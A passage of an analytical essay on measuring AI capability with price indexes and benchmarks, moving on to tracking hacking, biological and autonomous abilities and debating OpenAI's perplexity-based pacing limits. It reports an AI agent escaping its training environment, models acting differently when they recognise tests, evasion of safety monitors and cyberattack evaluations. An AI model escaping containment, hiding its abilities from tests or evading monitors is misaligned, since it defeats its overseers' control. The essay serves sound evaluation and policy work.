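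The reason is the same as in the example with four models. With point estimates, the average capability of the models on sale rose by almost the same amount on both scales, 1.48 standard deviations on the original and 1.55 on the new one. But the estimated price of each unit of capability was half as high on the new scale. On the original scale, better quality should have raised log prices by 0.96 a year. They rose by 0.07, and the difference is the fall of 0.89. On the new scale, better quality should have raised them by only 0.46.

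The distances between models must have changed unevenly to have this effect. If every distance had doubled, as in a simple change of units, the slope would have halved and the capability gain would have doubled, leaving the index unchanged.

The scale without the six anchors is not necessarily more accurate, because it relies on the remaining four, which all test mathematics or programming. Two of those four also count as saturated by Zhu's measure, which means at least half of the top tenth of models score within five percentage points of full marks. We therefore can't tell whether 59% or 32% is closer to the truth.

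Other results depend less on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks from their capability scale, the estimated growth of the best models mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, around a main estimate of 0.55. Random removal is a milder test than removing most of the anchors, though. In their study of OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues estimated how quickly better rivals reduce demand for an unchanged model. The rates they got from their own capability scale and from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) were within 3% of each other. Demand responded slightly more to each unit of the ECI, but the best models gained slightly fewer ECI units a year, so the differences nearly cancelled.

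### Three ways to handle uncertain capabilities

Every capability score is an estimate, and some are much more certain than others. Zhu's median standard error is 0.135, but the largest is 3.3. Errors are smaller for the best models because companies and researchers test them on more benchmarks. The three methods in the table handle this uncertainty differently.

The point-estimate method treats each estimated capability as if it were exactly right.

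Regression calibration moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month. The share of its distance from that average that a model keeps is

λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the model's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around the average. Zhu's main version estimates τ² at 0.275. A model with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 0.5 keeps 52%. A surprising score based on little evidence therefore counts for less.

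In the plausible-values method, Zhu drew twenty possible capabilities for each model from the range that fits its test scores, calculated the index once with each set, and combined the results. The final index therefore reflects the uncertainty in the capability estimates, but the method makes capability look cheaper than it is. The draws ignore prices, so by chance a cheap, weak model sometimes gets a high capability and an expensive, strong one gets a low capability. This weakens the measured link between capability and price, which flattens the slope and makes the index fall more slowly.

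Zhu does not know which method is right for these data. The choice matters much less without the six anchors, because the three slopes are then nearly equal.

### Why agreement with other measures proves little

Zhu also compared the capability scale with outside measures. The scale's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, and an absolute correlation of 0.70 with Arena's ranking by human votes across 69 models. Zhu writes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass these checks.

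The ECI is also not independent evidence, since Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch AI's own collection. Both checks compare only how the models rank. Zhu's two scales ranked the models almost identically, yet prices fell 59% a year on one and 32% on the other.

Even release dates would pass a check based on correlation, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Their correlation with Zhu's scale was 0.88. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared another popular index with six alternatives, including release date, across 20 models and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.97.

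Zhu's scale did worse on a harder check. For each of five benchmarks with results for individual questions, Zhu estimated the models' ability from that benchmark's questions alone and compared the resulting ranking with the main scale. The median correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. The chess comparison used just 20 models of similar capability, so its low correlation may not mean much.

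### One ability or several?

A single number makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, and they mostly are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one common factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper attributes this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

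Time can create such a factor even when the abilities are unrelated. Among schoolchildren of different ages, height and vocabulary are correlated because older children are taller and know more words. A second paper by Zhu, *One Capability or Many?* (2026), examined 96 versions of recent models with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release dates explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that the drop may not be real.

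Zhu then tested whether one number was enough to predict results on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or jobs that require tools. For each one, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage was statistically clear with the kind of prediction method that worked best, but it reversed with another kind. One number seems to capture most, but not all, of what these benchmarks measure.

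Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an early study that found three (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning). A later study, cited in *One Capability or Many?*, found eight. Some of this disagreement comes from the statistical rules researchers use to decide when to stop counting.

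The common factor may also have weakened as companies developed reasoning models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. But the later group had only four models, and the factor still explained more than 90% when Krakauer analysed models from all periods together.

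Specific gaps between abilities are easier to establish. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores that the best small open-weight models could reach. By the end of the period its data covers, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could get about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Larger models still had a clear advantage in knowledge after small ones had nearly mastered this kind of mathematics.

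When models improve faster in some subjects than in others, an index's growth depends on its mix of tests. Suppose the best model gains 3 units in mathematics and 1 unit in knowledge in a year. An index that weights the two equally rises by 2 units, and one that gives mathematics three quarters of the weight rises by 2.5, though both rank the new model above the old one. Zhu removed the six anchors, which shifted the links between old and new models from knowledge towards mathematics and programming. That shift could have changed the distances between them even without any contamination.

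### Looking for contamination directly

A more direct way to detect contamination is to reword the questions. A model that has memorised a question, rather than learned the skill it tests, should do worse on a paraphrase. Xiao and Cheng first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. They found that this training had raised scores by about 19 percentage points, after allowing for paraphrases that were harder for every model. They found no such effect in models trained only on legitimate practice material.

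They then applied it to 47 public models on four benchmarks. When the models were ranked on paraphrased questions instead of the originals, no model moved more than three places, and the correlation was 0.997. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed clear signs that the model had benefited more than the others. In a simulation, the ranking didn't change much until half of the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half of the questions.

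This is some reason to trust the rankings but little reason to trust the measured progress. The method compares models with each other, so it would miss a leak that helped them all equally. Suppose leaks add 3 points to every model's score in one year and 10 points two years later. The ranking within each year would be correct, but measured progress would be 7 points too large.

The 47 models are also old, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation in reasoning models. A company could defeat the test by training on paraphrases.

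Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for contamination in newer models by comparing scores on two mathematics tests. The AIME 2025 competition took place in February 2025, so models released before then cannot have trained on its problems. If later models did, their AIME scores should be unusually high for their scores on MATH-500, an older test. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better on AIME than expected, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). A small effect remains possible, and contamination of MATH-500 could hide a larger one.

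*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compared models' scores under clean conditions with their scores after deliberate changes, such as deleting or rewriting information. Some scores rose, although such changes should not improve performance. The paper suggests that the altered material may have triggered recall of questions the models had seen. The effect varied in size between models, so two similar scores may not be equally trustworthy. This evidence is indirect, because memory is only one possible explanation for the gains.

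### When developers aim for the index

Companies can raise their models' scores without seeing any of the test questions, by training on similar ones. Designers write benchmarks with current models in mind, and companies then improve their models on those benchmarks. Krakauer points out that human intelligence tests have no equivalent of this cycle.

If practice on programming tests also makes a model better at real programming, an index should count the gain. Training for a test is a problem when the gain does not carry over beyond the test, as happened with most of the gain when Singh and colleagues trained models on Arena data. Paraphrasing the questions would not reveal this, because the model has learned to answer that kind of question.

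A hedonic index counts inflated test scores as a fall in prices. Suppose test-specific training raises the average model's measured capability by 0.2 standard deviations in a year, with no improvement elsewhere. At Zhu's pre-specified slope of 0.56, the index would show an extra price fall of about 11%, even though buyers had gained nothing.

Using many benchmarks makes an index harder to manipulate, since a developer would have to train for all of them to get the full effect. But a few anchor benchmarks can have far more influence than the rest. In Zhu's data, 40% of the scores on the anchors came from developers, who can choose which results to publish, compared with 19% on other benchmarks.

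Ho and colleagues suggest a way to detect test-specific training. Researchers would estimate capability twice, once from benchmarks that companies have optimised for and once from benchmarks they have not. If a company's models do much better on the first estimate, test-specific training is a likely cause. The method needs benchmarks that companies ignore, and companies may start optimising for them once researchers use them this way.

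### The case for using an index anyway

Official statisticians already work with imperfect measures of quality, some supplied by the sellers. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' trial regressions for cloud computing sometimes used a provider's own performance benchmark. Other economists had too few observations for a regression, so they divided Amazon's cloud prices by a unit of computing power that Amazon had defined. For microprocessors, the estimated price fall depended heavily on the choice of measure.

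Not adjusting for quality also affects the result. The matched-model index falls 7% a year, and all six of Zhu's main estimates of the yearly fall are at least four times that. However, the difference is statistically clear only when the scale includes all ten anchors.

An agency could therefore publish a range instead of a single rate. Together, the margins of error of Zhu's six estimates run from a 19% rise to a 70% fall a year. A range that wide would have limited use in adjusting GDP, but it would stop readers from treating 40% as settled.

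Keeping questions secret or replacing them regularly would reduce contamination, but replacing them makes scores from different years harder to compare. When Xiao and Cheng used newly written questions of the same kind, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.97 overall but only 0.86 on HellaSwag, so even careful replacements may not measure quite the same thing. Evaluators would have to give each new set of questions to older models too. They could also keep some anchor questions permanently secret and run the tests themselves, so that comparisons between old and new models would not depend on companies' reports.

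Zhu also recommends auditing both the order of models and the distances between them. A statistical agency could remove each anchor benchmark in turn, rebuild the scale and publish how much the measured rate of progress changes. This would require only scores the agency had already collected. If removing one benchmark changed the rate by half, readers would know which benchmark to examine before relying on the index.

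## Could an index track dangerous capabilities?

Governments and AI developers worry most that a model might break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out long projects, including AI research, with little human control. An index could measure general AI progress quite accurately and still miss a sharp rise in any of these abilities.

Users' opinions are little help, because few people ask a chatbot to attack a network. Those who do are often refused, so they can't learn what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

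A market index fails for other reasons. It weights products by spending, so if hardly any customers want help with weapons, the index gives that ability almost no weight, however much damage it could do. The index also needs prices, and models that a company uses only internally have none. Such models can cause trouble before anyone outside has tried them, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has to cover unreleased models as well as products. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment used for training, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

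### Spending weights and harm weights

Suppose that ordinary work has 98% of the weight in an index and improves by 1% in a year, while a hazardous skill has 2% of the weight and quadruples. To make "quadruples" meaningful, let the skill be the number of successful break-ins that $1,000 of computing buys. A geometric index raises each component's growth to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

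1.01^0.98 × 4^0.02 = 1.038

The index rises by about 4%. It would have risen by the same amount if ordinary work had improved by 3.9% and the hazardous skill had not improved at all, so nobody could distinguish the two years by looking only at the total.

Weighting by potential harm would make the change visible, but the result then depends on the weight someone chooses:

| Weight of the hazardous skill | Rise in the index |
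|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 101% |

Spending weights come from sales records, but harm weights require estimates of how often people would misuse an ability and how much damage they would do. Past incidents offer some guidance for cybercrime, but an engineered pandemic has almost no precedent, and two careful experts could easily choose weights that differ tenfold.

Someone also needs the authority to choose. Developers now mostly make such judgments themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Governments have built little to replace this. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined a regulatory framework that one developer had proposed to policymakers. It found that the framework specified preemption, under which one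 law overrides others, much more fully than it did measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessing.

Even with perfect weights, a fall in one dangerous ability can cancel out a rise in another. If hacking ability doubles and biological ability halves, a geometric index with equal weights doesn't change, although the owners of computer networks are in more danger than before. For dangerous abilities, it therefore makes more sense to publish several series than to average them.

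### Separate series for cyber, biological and autonomous abilities

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, already reports its results by field. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, included these scores for six of the seven models tested:

| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | CVE-Bench (hacking) | Cybench (hacking) |
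|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 85.5 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek R1, gained only 1.5 points on the knowledge test but more than doubled its score on Cybench. This contrast is partly a ceiling effect, since all six models score near 90 on knowledge. But a ceiling effect cannot explain why gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has the lowest knowledge score and the second-highest Cybench score.

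Models rank in nearly the same order on programming tests and CVE-Bench, but programming scores are a much worse guide to Cybench results. Opus 4 and GPT-5 score about the same on CVE-Bench but 27 points apart on Cybench. A "cyber series" therefore has the same weakness as a general index, on a smaller scale, because its growth depends on which hacking tests it includes.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by testing a whole attack. TechInformed describes a simulation in which a model must move through a company's network, tamper with its software build system, and then steal data. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, reached step 17 on average. The previous leader among open-weight models, GLM-5.2, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The government agencies that ran the test concluded that K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise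 systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial network access.

The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3's 17 steps probably represent less than 60% of the work needed to reach 28.5. Completions of the whole attack are easier to interpret. In earlier tests, four publicly available models with closed weights finished it, and the most capable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

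The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. According to The Decoder, it put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Unlike an ECI point, a month means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The lag also estimates how long defenders have between the first appearance of an ability and the day anyone can download a model that has it. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". But the lag alone doesn't show whether the abilities are dangerous, because it could be four months whether the leading models can break into a bank or only into a practice server.

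Biological ability is harder to track, because a multiple-choice test on virology measures what a model knows, not whether it would help a beginner in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct test, in which evaluators ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measure how much access raises their success rate.

Such trials are slow and need many people. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, evaluators would need about 184 people in each group to detect the difference by the same statistical standards as for blind votes. They would also need new people for every model, since someone who has done the exercise is no longer a novice. A small trial that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that a model is safe.

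METR's time horizon is the main series for autonomous work. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment of four AI companies in February and March 2026, gives a horizon of more than two days. This is only a lower limit because the task set was saturated. Customers also want longer horizons from coding agents, so the series doesn't separate dangerous autonomy from useful autonomy.

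### When the last missing skill arrives

Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. A model completes each of the first four 95% of the time but the last only 1% of the time, so the attack works in 0.8% of attempts. If the next model raises the last step to 50%, the attack works in 41% of attempts. The average success rate over the five steps has risen only from 76% to 86%, while the attack's success rate has risen fiftyfold. If the next model had instead improved the first four steps to 99%, the attack would still have succeeded less than 1% of the time.

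An average therefore can't show how close a model is to a working attack, and a series tracking success at the whole attack would stay near zero until shortly before the jump. Whether the missing step prevents an attack also depends on who is using the model. A skilled criminal may be able to do that step without the model's help, in which case the previous model was already dangerous.

Many safety policies use thresholds for this reason. In these if-then commitments, a developer promises particular safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches a specified ability. Sixteen companies signed commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The commitments only work if somebody can tell when a model has reached the threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to do this.

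Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research illustrate the difficulty. Of the two that SmarterX summarises, one is met if models could fully replace the company's research staff, and includes a cost limit with a factor of five. The other is met if the rate of progress doubles. Neither has a simple test, because research staff do many different things and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic has updated its threshold for research automation since that summary, according to the contents of its August report.

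Outside experts with unusual access could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A continuous series would at least show how close the estimates are to the threshold, whereas a yes-or-no verdict leaves people to argue only about whether it has been crossed.

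The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the best measures of research automation are trade secrets, a published series will have to rely on worse ones, unless an auditor can publish the results without the underlying data.

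### The price of a fixed attack

Economic statisticians offer a better alternative to a yes-or-no line. Evaluators could fix a hazardous task, such as completing one particular simulated attack, and track the cheapest way to achieve it. If attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying, the expected cost is

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

Suppose that in the first year an attempt costs $1,000 and works 10% of the time, so a success costs $10,000. In the second year the price per attempt falls to $400 and the success rate rises to 50%, so a success costs $800. In the third year the best model doesn't improve, but a small model matches it at $40 per attempt, and the cost per success falls to $80.

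| Year | Best success rate | Cheapest attempt at that rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 50% | $400 | $800 |
| 3 | 50% | $40 | $80 |

A chart of success rates would show no change in the third year, even though the number of people who could afford the attack may have grown the most that year. Prices at fixed performance have fallen quickly for ordinary tasks, and there is no obvious reason why hazardous tasks would be different. The measure also has a unit that a finance ministry can understand, and it needs no harm weights, although someone still has to choose the tasks.

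However, evaluators would get no warning from it before the first success. While the chance of success is zero, the cost of a success is undefined, just as a mobile phone had no price before anyone could buy one. Evaluators would also need to track easier versions of the task, such as reaching the halfway point of the simulated attack.

The formula also leaves out some of the obstacles an attacker faces. Someone using a closed model may have to get around its refusals, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. The developer can't do this to someone running an open-weight model on rented chips, so an attack with the same computing bill would be more accessible. For biological weapons, the model may be a small part of the cost, next to equipment, materials and practical skill. The measure therefore suits cyberattacks best. Even there, defenses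 improve, so the price of breaking into a 2026 network would gradually stop indicating how much danger a 2028 network faces.

For unreleased models, developers could give an auditor the computing cost instead of a market price. The auditor might prefer to publish only the change in cost, since criminals could use a detailed table to choose which model to buy.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also deliberately weaken the link between a model's general ability and its hazardous abilities. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%.

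On 3 December the model still led the open-weight models on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A model can therefore lose part of a dangerous skill and still be the best of its class on a general measure. The removal may also have weakened other abilities, but checking that would require general scores for both versions.

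The size of the loss depends on the unit. The success rate fell by 9.5 points, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% and cut the odds of success by more than half. In log-odds, the removal cancelled about 27% of the gain the new model would otherwise have made over its predecessor. If an index gave hacking 2% of the weight and measured it by the odds of success, the total would fall by 1.6%, which a reader would take for noise.

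The trend since the previous model is still clearly upward. Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks in the government simulation, and K3.1 Pro is far ahead of it on the hacking test even after the removal. Its weights have been public since November, so other people can try to train the missing knowledge back in, or give the model the documents left out of its training. Evaluators would have to repeat the test on these modified versions to know how long the reduction lasts.

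### Should perplexity set the pace?

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested the opposite approach, a single general measure that would govern how fast companies advance. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

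log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki's main argument for tracking perplexity is that it could give advance warning of dangers nobody is testing for, because surprising new abilities have mostly come from better prediction, whereas a hacking test covers only hacking. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 on OpenAI's scale, without knowing what they will be. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Davidmanheim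 (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

The proposal is based on log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the earlier rate but would take less than seven weeks at the recent one, which is very little time to develop a new way of monitoring models.

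Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Under their proposal, limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. As Constantin points out, they don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

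Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

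| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which uses mostly private benchmarks. They are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's public scores, but the public index has a similar gap between GPT-4o and o3.

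*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's perplexity curve, which hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Someone watching only perplexity would have thought AI had not improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful because pretraining has been improving fast again since GPT-5.3.

A limit on perplexity alone could also change how developers train models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Kaplan's concerns that such a limit would give companies a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

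In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used a regression much like a hedonic one to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit. Ivanov is not sure the result carries over to closed models. Under a real limit, companies would also put more effort into everything except pretraining, so the slowdown could well be smaller than half.

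The measure also has technical problems. A model's perplexity depends on how its developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.60, and the second model appears to have passed OpenAI's window. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but each company also tests on its own private text, so for now only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

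Developers could also make a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Any text with a Z in it would make its perplexity much worse. A subtler change could also work. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.68 gave a probability of one in a billion to a token that makes up one in 200 tokens of the test text, its log-perplexity would rise to about 0.78, but it might be just as capable. An auditor who could inspect the individual predictions would spot this quickly, but a published average wouldn't reveal it.

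For dangerous abilities, the most serious objection may be that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes this objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development. A limit of 0.70 might come long before any new danger or shortly after it. Pachocki accepts part of this, since the proposal itself lists detachment from practical evaluations as a weakness, according to Larsen and colleagues. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit would be good but other ways of slowing development would be better.

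According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check them. A capability score like the ECI would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But it would still average dangerous abilities with harmless ones, so detecting particular dangers would depend mostly on the separate tests. Perplexity could also serve as an early warning, since a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

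### Capability is only one part of risk

A more capable model is not always more dangerous in use. Suppose a model's chance of completing an attack doubles from 20% to 40%, while better safeguards reduce the share of attempts that get past them from 10% to 1%. The chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and succeeds falls from 2% to 0.4%, but a capability series would show only the doubling.

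A low estimate of risk may reflect limited capabilities rather than good safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic argued that as of July 2026 there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

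They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make their abilities and intentions look more harmless than they are.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report for their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

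If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, that reason for reassurance will stop holding as they improve. A capability series could help show when that happens. A developer could state which score limits its safety argument depends on, for example that no model completes a certain simulated attack without help. When a new model exceeds one of those limits, the developer would have to justify its claim of low risk again, this time with evidence about the safeguards and the model's behaviour.
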